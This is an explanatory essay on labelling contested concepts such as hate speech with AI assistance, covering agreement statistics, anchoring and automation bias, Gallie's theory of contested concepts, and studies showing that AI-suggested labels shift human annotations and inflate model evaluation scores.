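# Labelling Contested Concepts with AI Assistance, and What It Does to Human Oversight

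## How human labels are used to supervise AI, and how AI came to help make them

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples so that developers can train or test a computer system with them. The examples might be photographs, tumour slides or comments under a news story. Some labels record a fact, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others record a judgement, such as whether a comment is hateful, and developers rely on these to get an AI system to recognise hateful text or avoid producing it. People find such judgements easy to make but hard to turn into a formal rule.

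People used to write these labels on their own. Now a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) often gives its input first. Co-annotation is labelling in which an AI system offers a label, an explanation or both, and a person gives the final label.

### From guideline to dataset

The developers first write a guideline, or codebook, in which they define the category and explain what to do with awkward cases. They recruit annotators, who may be crowdworkers, employees or specialists, to read the examples and label them. Several people usually label the same example, since any one of them may be careless or eccentric. The developers then check the labels, combine them and store the result as a dataset.

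In an invented example, ten annotators read this comment from a local news site without AI help: "This town took in four hundred of them and nobody asked us. Now you don't hear English on the bus." Four call it hateful and six do not. These are blind labels, which people give before, or without, seeing any AI output.

A developer can store this result as a majority label or a soft label. The majority label keeps only the most common answer, "not hateful", so the comment looks the same as one that all ten annotators judged not hateful. The soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer, 0.4 for "hateful" and 0.6 for "not hateful".

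Neither form records why the four dissented. They may have misread the guideline, clicked carelessly, or held a different view of what hatred is. In the last case, "hateful" is a contested concept, meaning that competent users disagree about how to apply it correctly, for reasons that more facts would not settle. Some annotators may have had no view until they were asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

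### What developers do with the labels

The most direct use of human labels is to train a classifier, a program that sorts new comments into hateful and not hateful so that a website can hide some of them.

A second use is to train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developers combine the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. They train the reward model on the combined rankings so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model until it tends to produce outputs that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model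 directly on the preferences, but they depend on the same human judgements.

Developers also use human labels as an answer key for testing a finished system. They hold back part of the dataset, run the system on it and count how often its output matches the labels. They often summarise the results with the F1 score. Suppose the majority labels mark 10 of 100 test comments as hateful, and a classifier flags 12 comments, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 8 in 12. Its recall, the share of hateful comments that it flagged, is 8 in 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the lower figure, and is 0.73 here.

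Suppose the comment about the bus is one of the four false alarms. If two of the six annotators who passed it had labelled it hateful instead, the majority label would be "hateful", the false alarm would become a hit, and F1 would rise to 0.78 with no change to the classifier or its outputs.

### Measuring agreement

Developers usually check how much the annotators agreed before they trust a dataset. Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, and on the bus comment 21 of those pairs match, or 47%. A dataset's score is the average over all its comments.

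Raw agreement overstates how reliable labels are when one label is rare, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. Two annotators who each marked 10 comments in 100 as hateful at random would match on about 82, because both would usually say "not hateful". Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two annotators match on 90 comments, they exceed chance by 8 out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44. If each had marked half the comments as hateful, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80. Cohen's kappa is used for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for more.

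Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some labels are missing, and with scales as well as categories. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a practical difference. In Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. On fiscal policy they agreed 88% of the time, and alpha was 0.73. For emotive rhetoric, alpha was just below zero. James notes that researchers do not share a fixed threshold for an acceptable score, and with 100 texts and a rare category, changing one label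 can shift alpha considerably.

A low agreement score may simply reflect a bad guideline. For one of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same three people had already labelled those texts once, which may explain part of the gain. Still, the gain is large enough that researchers should try a better guideline before calling a category contested.

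Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. They may stand in for the designers, applying the company's own idea of hatefulness to cases it has no time to read, which Coyne calls extension. They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative group entitled to settle how the system behaves. If a company wants only its own policy applied, it can overrule the four dissenters on the bus comment without losing anything. But if it wants to know how the public sees the comment, it has learned something from the 40% and has little reason to demand a high kappa.

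### From writing labels to checking them

Annotators have moved from generating labels to auditing machine output, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected from almost 31,000. The review calls this arrangement "human-as-verifier". It argues that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible machine suggestion than to make the mental effort to disagree, and that once a dataset runs to millions of items, people only spot-check it. It also criticises the usual statistics, because agreement measures reward developers for removing dissenting annotators and F1 assumes a single, stable truth.

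The review is better evidence that the shift exists than of how large it is. Three researchers grouped the papers by theme, but they did not estimate what share of the world's labelling now works this way or pool results on how strongly suggestions influence people. More than half the papers come from two conferences on human-computer interaction, CHI and CSCW, and the review leaves out journals and most of what practitioners write.

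People began using AI to help with labelling largely to cut costs. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, gave experts AI-extracted details of events in the news. The experts used the AI's suggestions 60% of the time, and extraction took 25% less time, although the AI working alone was far from replacing them. In the most common mixed workflow, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a model labels everything and people see only the items on which its confidence is low. Nobody would then read the bus comment if the model was confident about it, even if people would have disagreed deeply.

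Nakamura and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 language models they tested agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and that models and people had difficulty with the same texts. They conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence. Munir and colleagues also think that disagreement often signals something other than error, but they want to protect the human dissent that machine labelling might remove. The two groups differ over whether it matters who makes the judgement, and comparing agreement scores cannot settle that question.

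### The forms of help

AI help can be slight or intrusive. A suggested label, such as "hateful", appears beside the comment before the annotator decides, perhaps with a confidence score. A pre-filled label is already selected, so an annotator who does nothing accepts it, and one who disagrees has to change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

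An explanation gives reasons, as free text, highlighted words or a cited rule. For the bus comment, it might highlight "them" and give the reason that the writer treats newcomers as a faceless mass. The annotator may instead see a case for each side, with a second passage giving reasons to read the comment as a complaint about a council decision. Researchers call it debate when two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges, and consultancy when a single system argues for one answer. *Double Triangle Annotation* uses a simpler method related to debate for historical documents, showing a human jury two conflicting model outputs where other tools would show one suggestion to accept or reject.

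When to show annotators the model's output is a separate choice. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, revealed it only after annotators had made their first judgement. This preserves a blind label for comparison, but annotators must do the work before they get any help.

### Three biases

Psychologists have names for several ways in which such help can distort a judgement, and writers on AI often run them together.

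Anchoring is the influence of a first value or answer on a later judgement. Suppose an annotator would have scored the bus comment 30 out of 100 for hatefulness, but sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 50. The annotator has moved 20 of the 50 points between the two scores, so the "weight of advice" is 0.4. This is not necessarily a mistake, because averaging in a competent and independent second opinion is often sensible.

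Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, an annotator reads the bus comment, notices that the writer has quoted it to mock it, sees the AI's label "hateful", and clicks "hateful" anyway. Some researchers count anchoring on machine advice as one part of automation bias, but the two can be measured separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. AI help improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, which was the study's measure of automation bias. Anchoring appeared as a partial shift towards the AI's figure, which counted for nearly as much in the final estimate as the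 expert's own first figure.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An annotator with this bias who thinks complaints about immigration are generally hateful stops reading when the AI agrees, but would dismiss an AI label of "not hateful". Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found this pattern among 28 pathology experts on the same kind of task. The experts followed the AI more closely when it matched their own mistaken first estimate. Confirmation bias can therefore leave the 40% unchanged while making everyone more confident.

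These effects can be measured on tumour slides because someone can count the cells, but there is no equivalent count for how hateful the bus comment is. Suppose the share of people who call it hateful rises to 60% when the AI suggests "hateful" and falls to 25% when it suggests "not hateful". The suggestions clearly changed people's judgements, but no one could say which judgements they made worse. People may also resist suggestions least when opinion is divided. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people may confirm any suggestion within the plausible range, and both labels are plausible for a comment like this one.

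### Scalable oversight and the missing answer key

Labelling with AI help is a small, everyday case of the larger problem of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define this as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that still works once the models outperform people. Most of the methods, including debate, use AI to help a person judge AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

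Researchers usually test whether a method works by checking its results against correct answers. In the "sandwiching" design that Bowman and colleagues adopt, non-experts use an AI system that knows more than they do but is unreliable, and experts check the outcome at the end. For their own trial, they replaced the experts with existing test answers. Participants answered exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With a chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only four people did each task, but the results are easy to interpret because every question had a known correct answer.

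Current protocols break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that one person can judge each clearly and correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, and doubt that it holds for "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Yet most of the research they propose still needs stand-in tasks with a known truth, such as questions that specialists can answer and laypeople cannot. Judges also bring their own beliefs to the task, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, and without an answer key it is hard to tell whether a belief misled the judge or was one the judge was entitled to hold.

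No specialist has the correct answer for the bus comment. An AI system suggests a label, a person approves it, and the approved label is then used as a human judgement to train or test the next AI system. How useful is that supervision if the AI helped form the judgement and no agreed answer exists?

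## Deciding whether a category is contested

Knowing whether the annotators really disagree about what hatred is helps a developer decide what to do about the four-to-six split on the bus comment. Philosophers have described what a real disagreement over a concept looks like.

### Gallie's seven conditions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) observed that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera still agree on what "painted in oils" means, whereas people who disagree about whether it is a work of art probably disagree about what counts as one. Gallie thought that "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" were like "work of art". People keep disputing the proper use of these terms, and each side has respectable arguments, but no argument ends the dispute.

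Gallie's invented example is a bowling contest with no points or judges. Each team has its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and its supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams can admit this without agreeing that it is the best.

Gallie derived seven conditions from the example:

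1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to make a value judgement.
2. The thing it judges is complex, with several parts or features.
3. People can rank those features differently. Democracy may mean chiefly the power to remove a government, equal access to office, or constant participation by citizens.
4. The concept is open, so new circumstances may change what counts in ways nobody can predict.
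5. Its users know that others dispute their use, and understand something of the others' criteria.
6. All of them accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as the long tradition of revolts against inequality in the case of democracy.
7. Their competition plausibly sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

The first five of Gallie's seven conditions define a contested concept. He added the other two, the exemplar and the benefit of competition, to explain why people are justified in continuing to use one word.

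The table applies the conditions to three categories that annotators might label.

| Condition | "Hate speech" | "Harmful advice" | "Spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | Yes, it condemns | Yes, it condemns | Mildly |
| Complex | Target, hostility, intent, effect | Risk, severity, the reader's vulnerability and freedom to choose | Unwanted, sent in bulk, often deceptive |
| Rival rankings | Intent first, or effect first | Safety first, or free choice first | Seldom matter, as the features usually occur together |
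| Open | New code words, reclaimed slurs | New treatments, new uses of chatbots | New tricks, much the same idea |
| Users recognise the dispute | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Shared exemplar | Calls to exterminate a people | Telling a diabetic to stop insulin | Bulk mail selling fake pills |
| Competition helps | Unclear | Plausibly | Little competition to speak of |

Hate speech fits Gallie's account well, with one amendment. Gallie wrote only about valued achievements, but the political theorist Michael Freeden has pointed out that people also contest concepts of things they condemn. Harmful advice fits partly, because much of the argument over a piece of advice is about medical or legal questions that evidence can settle. Spam mostly doesn't fit. People may disagree about whether a charity's mailing is spam, but they tend to stop disagreeing once they learn whether the recipient signed up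 for it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, also use spam detection as an example of a more empirical task than hate speech detection.

### Objections and replies

Gallie anticipated the objection that these disputes are mere confusion, since one word may cover two concepts and people would have nothing to argue about if they separated them. If one bowling team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they may not be playing the same game. Gallie answered that both teams learned from the same exemplar, or model of how to play, and weighted its features differently, so they are competing to do the same thing well. He conceded that this has to be shown case by case, and that it is always fair to ask the parties whether they really mean the same achievement.

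Ernest Gellner objected that, in appealing to an exemplar, Gallie wrote as if an uncontested, fully determinate version of each concept were hidden away somewhere. The exemplar also faces a dilemma. If the rivals share enough to be discussing one concept, they may share enough to settle the dispute, and if they share less, they may be using different concepts. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, thinks it is easy to see how people talk past each other but harder to explain how they avoid it. Brun's explanation draws on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On this view, two people may start from many of the same cases and still reach rival accounts of what those cases have in common. Ronald Dworkin similarly distinguished a shared concept, such as fairness, from the different conceptions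 people have of it.

This also helps answer the suspicion that hate speech is only vague at its edges. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite research in which people in eight countries all saw support for mass murder as very harmful but differed widely over sexually explicit language. Jeremy Waldron has stressed that an "essentially" contested concept is contested at its core, and people seem to agree about the core of hate speech. But they can condemn a call for murder for different reasons, one because of the writer's intent and another because of the fear it causes. Those reasons lead to different judgements only on a comment like the one about the bus.

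The last objection is that "essentially" claims too much, because no one can know that a dispute will never end. John Gray and Barry Clarke feared that the idea leads to relativism, with any eccentric use as good as another. Christine Swanton replied that some uses can still be better than others, and Norman Care argued that institutions can reach "practical closure", a temporary settlement they make because they have to act. Brun does not use the word "essentially", and annotation projects can also omit it, since they only need to know whether a concept is contested now.

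### Sorting a disagreement

In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that does not. This suggests checking for carelessness, missing context and a vague guideline first, and considering a difference in values only for disagreement that those don't explain.

Repeat labelling tests whether carelessness explains the disagreement. The same ten annotators label the same comment again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. If none of them had a settled view of the bus comment and each said "hateful" at random four times in ten, each would repeat the earlier answer with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the chance that at least nine of the ten would do so is about 1.5%. If nine do repeat their answers, random clicking is a poor explanation.

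The test has limits. Zhang and colleagues note that people's beliefs change, so someone may label an item differently the second time because they changed their mind. Someone who misread the guideline the first time will probably misread it again, so a repeated label may still be a mistake.

Attention checks cost less than repeat labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied German TikTok comments about immigration, and inserted items that told annotators which answers to choose. They dropped one recruit who passed only two of three checks, and another who passed the checks but agreed very little with the others about which comments were hostile (average kappa 0.13). The second recruit may have been a poor reader or a sincere dissenter. Low agreement alone cannot show which, but repeat labelling would at least have shown whether the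 answers were stable.

Annotators may disagree because they lack context. To test this, the developer adds the parent post, the video or some information about the author, and checks whether the labels converge. The TikTok annotators saw only the text, and an expert who relabelled 120 of the comments noted that some were unclear without the video.

More context does not always improve agreement much. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the targeted communities to label 100 posts for each of three slurs, used against LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women. Alpha was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 respectively. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the post's author belonged to the community and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider, so the assumption about the author's group made little difference to agreement.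 This does not show that the remaining disagreement comes from values, because the annotators still knew little about each author's intent or audience, and only 21 people completed the task.

If the guideline is vague, the developer rewrites it and has people label the examples again. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten annotators whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. The annotators seemed to draw the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in different places. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Alpha on the resulting label was 0.49 in a pilot of 200 comments. Some of that gain may have come from recruiting new annotators and dropping two of them.

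It also helps to have annotators record which rule they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two annotators cite different rules for the same comment, the guideline probably needs an order of priority. If they cite the same rule and still choose different labels, the problem is the rule's wording or where each annotator sets the threshold.

Agreement under a new rule does not prove that the old one was merely vague. A rule that every complaint about immigrant numbers is hateful would also produce agreement, but by taking a side. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a moral choice. So the developer should ask the annotators who changed their labels whether the new wording matches what they had always taken the rule to mean. Some may answer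 that they are now following a rule they think is wrong.

**A difference in values.** In the remaining test, annotators exchange reasons, preferably in writing and anonymously, and then label again. Someone who replies "I hadn't noticed that this was a quotation" made a mistake. If each side can state the other's reasons fairly and neither changes its labels, the disagreement meets Gallie's condition that rivals understand each other's criteria, and a difference in values is the best remaining explanation. A changed label is harder to interpret, because good arguments sometimes win people over, as in Gallie's bowling contest, but people also give way to a confident colleague.

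### How VariErr separates error from variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned this exchange of reasons into a fixed procedure. They used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement is true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 such pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote one sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 justifications in total.

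At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 justifications, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They each decided whether every justification made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements in total. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own justification for it. Otherwise they kept the label, even if it conflicted with another label for the same pair.

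In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to be judged is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted that reasoning. One chose "true", but all four, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected the justification. One chose "false" because the price is in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reasoning, so it counted as an error, although two of the other three accepted it.

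Alpha was 0.35 on the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that annotators still stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The peer test would raise alpha somewhat in any case, because it removes labels that other people reject. The self-judgements are more informative. Annotators withdrew about 11% of their own justifications, and 188 of the 500 pairs contained at least one error by this definition. Yet the average number of different labels per pair fell only from about 1.76 to 1.5. Much of the disagreement was therefore between labels that annotators still stood by.

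*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from stable differences between annotators.

For a contested concept, self-judgement is the safer rule. If three peers could strike out a label, someone with an unusual view of hatred would lose the label for being outnumbered, as in majority voting. The drawback is that stubborn people keep their mistakes. Self-judgement is also not fully independent, because the annotators read everyone's justifications before deciding whether to stand by their own. The researchers tried the method on inference, where the arguments are mostly about meaning and logic. They expect it to work for other tasks, but people may be slower to give up a justification that expresses a moral view.

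### Asking what people think, or what the rule says

After these tests, the developer still has to choose between a descriptive task, which asks annotators for their own judgement, and a prescriptive task, which asks them to apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should make this choice deliberately, and ran an experiment to show the difference between the two.

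In one experiment, 60 annotators were randomly split into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Their average agreement was 73.9%, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Their average agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question about criteria but received only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, so the short definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. Many projects use something like that short definition and end up with labels that neither clearly survey opinion nor consistently apply a policy.

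A descriptive task can show how a group of people sees a comment if the developer specifies the group and recruits enough of its members. Four annotators out of ten is weak evidence about a whole town. Even if the ten are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would call the bus comment hateful runs from about 12% to 74%. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that used 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Even a very large sample could not settle what a website ought to do with the comment. A descriptive task also has no correct label to compare answers with, so it cannot distinguish a sincere belief from a slip without further tests.

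A prescriptive task can settle how a policy applies. Suppose the guideline says that complaints about the number of arrivals are not hateful unless they attribute bad qualities to the people arriving. Nine of the ten annotators might then label the bus comment not hateful, and the developer could ask the tenth which words seemed to break the rule. Disagreement now points to a misapplied rule or a gap in the guideline. The rule is also written down, so people can object to it. But high agreement is not evidence that the rule is right. The company has reached what Care calls practical closure. It has decided for now, but the four people who found the comment hateful may still think so.

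Deciding whether a category is contested corresponds roughly to Coyne's distinction between annotators who extend the designers' judgement and annotators who supply evidence about a community. The later choice of how to store a divided result arises mainly for the second, descriptive kind.

### Where annotators disagree

In a 2026 study of which examples people disagree about, Muhumuza and colleagues reanalysed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test portion, annotators disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that something was wrong with the post but differed over how bad it was.

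The researchers attribute this to different thresholds for hatred. They checked whether carelessness could explain it instead, using the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels on these boundary posts, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least half of the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes inattention less likely, but in a short post with one slur there may be little else to highlight. The researchers accept that, with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could still come from one misreading.

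The 42.6% figure should be read with care, because in the other 57% of disagreements at least one annotator chose "normal". Most disputes in the dataset were therefore partly about whether anything was wrong. "Offensive" is also the middle category, so annotators who disagree with it can choose the category on either side. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest testing their explanation by replacing the categories with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5, and seeing whether disagreement at the boundary falls. Even with a scale, someone would still have to decide which score gets a post removed.

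In the TikTok data, agreement depended heavily on the topic. Pairs of annotators agreed on 56% of labels for comments about criminal violence, 61% for border control, 65% for refugees and asylum, and 69% for Islam. They agreed on 95% of labels for comments rallying support for the far-right party AfD and 92% for a small group of comments that the researchers called "rejection rhetoric". The four contested topics had only 10 to 20 comments each, so their percentages could easily shift.

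Raw agreement also overstates reliability on the two clear topics, because annotators rarely applied the anti-immigrant label in either. For rejection rhetoric, with 12 comments, alpha was −0.03, no better than chance.

One annotator marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the other five marked between 18% and 33%. On the AfD comments, the same annotator was in line with the others. Although the annotators did not all see the same comments, this pattern looks more like a settled view about what economic complaints mean than like carelessness, which would probably have affected the AfD labels too.

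The guideline may explain some of the trouble with labelling comments about borders. Annotators had to decide whether a comment disparaged immigrants, and the guideline listed demands for stricter borders as one way of doing so. The outside expert withheld the label from some comments, with notes such as "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". An annotator who followed the list could reasonably have applied it. Rewriting that line and relabelling the comments would be an easy test to run before calling the topic contested.

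### Inferring each annotator's policy from the labels

VariErr depends on annotators explaining their labels. Psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached a decision, so Oesterling and colleagues doubt that annotators can do this reliably. Their alternative, the Annotator Policy Model, uses only the labels.

An AI model first lists features that might matter to safety, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject, and the researchers record which features each text contains. They fit a simple model to each annotator's labels using these features. In one version, this model is a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if these two features occur together", and any text that no rule covers counts as safe. Because the annotators' models all use the same features, the researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them seems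 to follow.

In a test with two simulated annotators, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, the method recovered the difference from their labels. For five AI annotators, the models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of held-out labels.

They then turned to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered well. The task was to judge the chatbot's answer, so the researchers treated these ratings as a misunderstanding. Other annotators marked answers unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without refusing. The instructions did not specify whether that was acceptable, and the researchers called this policy ambiguity. They also compared groups of annotators. In one conversation, the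 user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The method finds patterns but does not explain them. The researchers compared the rules with safety experts' labels to decide which patterns were misunderstandings and which were ambiguities. But an annotator who thinks a chatbot must challenge falsehoods might object to the change of subject on principle, rather than from a misunderstanding. With only 350 conversations per person, some rules may also reflect chance patterns in the data, and the researchers explicitly make no claim of a causal link between demographic group and values. The method could sensibly be used to find disagreements worth discussing with the annotators.

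### What a dispute over facts lacks

Gallie compared contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses. Scientists broadly share methods for deciding who is right, and most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out", but nothing similar decides between two views of art. People in a factual dispute largely agree about what would settle it, while people disputing a contested concept disagree about which considerations should count, and how much, as well as about the answer.

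Bowker (2026) gives a medical example in *When I say … essentially contested concept*. Doctors who stress professional autonomy and doctors who stress public accountability both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. The two groups rank the same goods differently, and neither has its facts wrong. Bowker calls that ranking a moral judgement rather than an empirical finding.

Many labels mix the two kinds of question. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe. A clinical trial could show whether tea helps a cough, but not how far a chatbot should respect someone's wish to try a home remedy when there is a small chance that the cough is something serious. A developer who asks the two questions separately can check the medical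 answers against evidence, as experimenters do when they test debate on disputed facts, but has nothing to check the other answers against.

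## Showing annotators a suggested label

Developers who show annotators a suggested label can fairly say that a person chose every label, since the annotator was free to reject any suggestion. But that freedom doesn't show how often annotators reject suggestions, which is hardest to find out for contested comments because they have no answer key.

### Suggestions without an answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at MIT, reports the most direct experiment on this. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York in 2022 about the pandemic and how participants had decided about vaccines. Community workers had drawn up a codebook of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Basing decisions on data", and annotators ticked every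 theme they thought applied. A second set, with 41 themes, was 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election.

Few of these themes are contested concepts in Gallie's sense. Recording that a speaker mentioned an employer, for example, doesn't require judging anyone. But annotators had to interpret what people meant, and their agreement in a trial run before the experiment was only low to medium.

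Each annotator worked in one condition, and five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a line under the excerpt that began "Suggested tags:" and listed the themes chosen by GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A third group saw the same line with the words "from AI" added. The last group saw GPT-4's choices highlighted among the answer boxes. No group saw reasons for the labels, so the study didn't test the effect of explanations, which might make a suggestion either more persuasive or easier to dispute. The researchers repeated the plain "Suggested tags:" version with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and also tried GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston excerpts.

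They measured influence by the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators choosing the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, so naming an AI as the source made little difference. Unanimity was most common when the answers were highlighted, and all five annotators then chose GPT-4's label in 38% of cases. Majorities accepted 65% of Llama's suggestions, a somewhat lower share than for GPT-4's.

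This measure counts only the labels GPT-4 proposed, so annotators who ticked more boxes would raise it without deferring to GPT-4. The F1 score, which penalises extra labels as well as missing ones, also rose. Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key for testing GPT-4, as a developer would. Across the 20 New York themes, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

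The increase varied by theme. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for the trust and relationships that community organisations had built, but stayed at 0.81 for hopes about life after the pandemic, perhaps because people already read those passages as GPT-4 did. If a developer cited the 0.79 average as proof that GPT-4 can replace human coders, that figure would partly reflect how readily the coders had accepted its answers. The researchers point out that nobody would normally recommend testing a model on labels it had influenced, but that a project does this when it asks people to review a model's output and then treats the result as ground truth.

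The suggestions also changed which motives appeared common among New Yorkers. Majorities in the control group found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. Majorities of the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19, as many as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels about whether to publish more statistics. But the paper lists only 12 excerpts to which GPT-4 itself applied the theme, so either annotators began to see it where GPT-4 hadn't suggested it, or one of the counts is wrong.

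The aided labels were not necessarily worse. Someone looking for 20 themes in a paragraph of speech will overlook a few, and a suggestion may prompt a useful second look. The two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided control group. This could be because the control group missed themes that both models caught, or because the models shared a reading that people don't. The researchers have released the annotations, so someone could compare the labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those from people who saw Llama's. The two sets of labels should be much the same if the suggestions only helped people notice themes they had overlooked, but should differ where the models differ if people were deferring to them.

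Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per New York excerpt compared with about 54 seconds unaided. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. They still rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful, and said they understood the task and the community better and felt more confident in their answers. The Boston results were similar on most measures.

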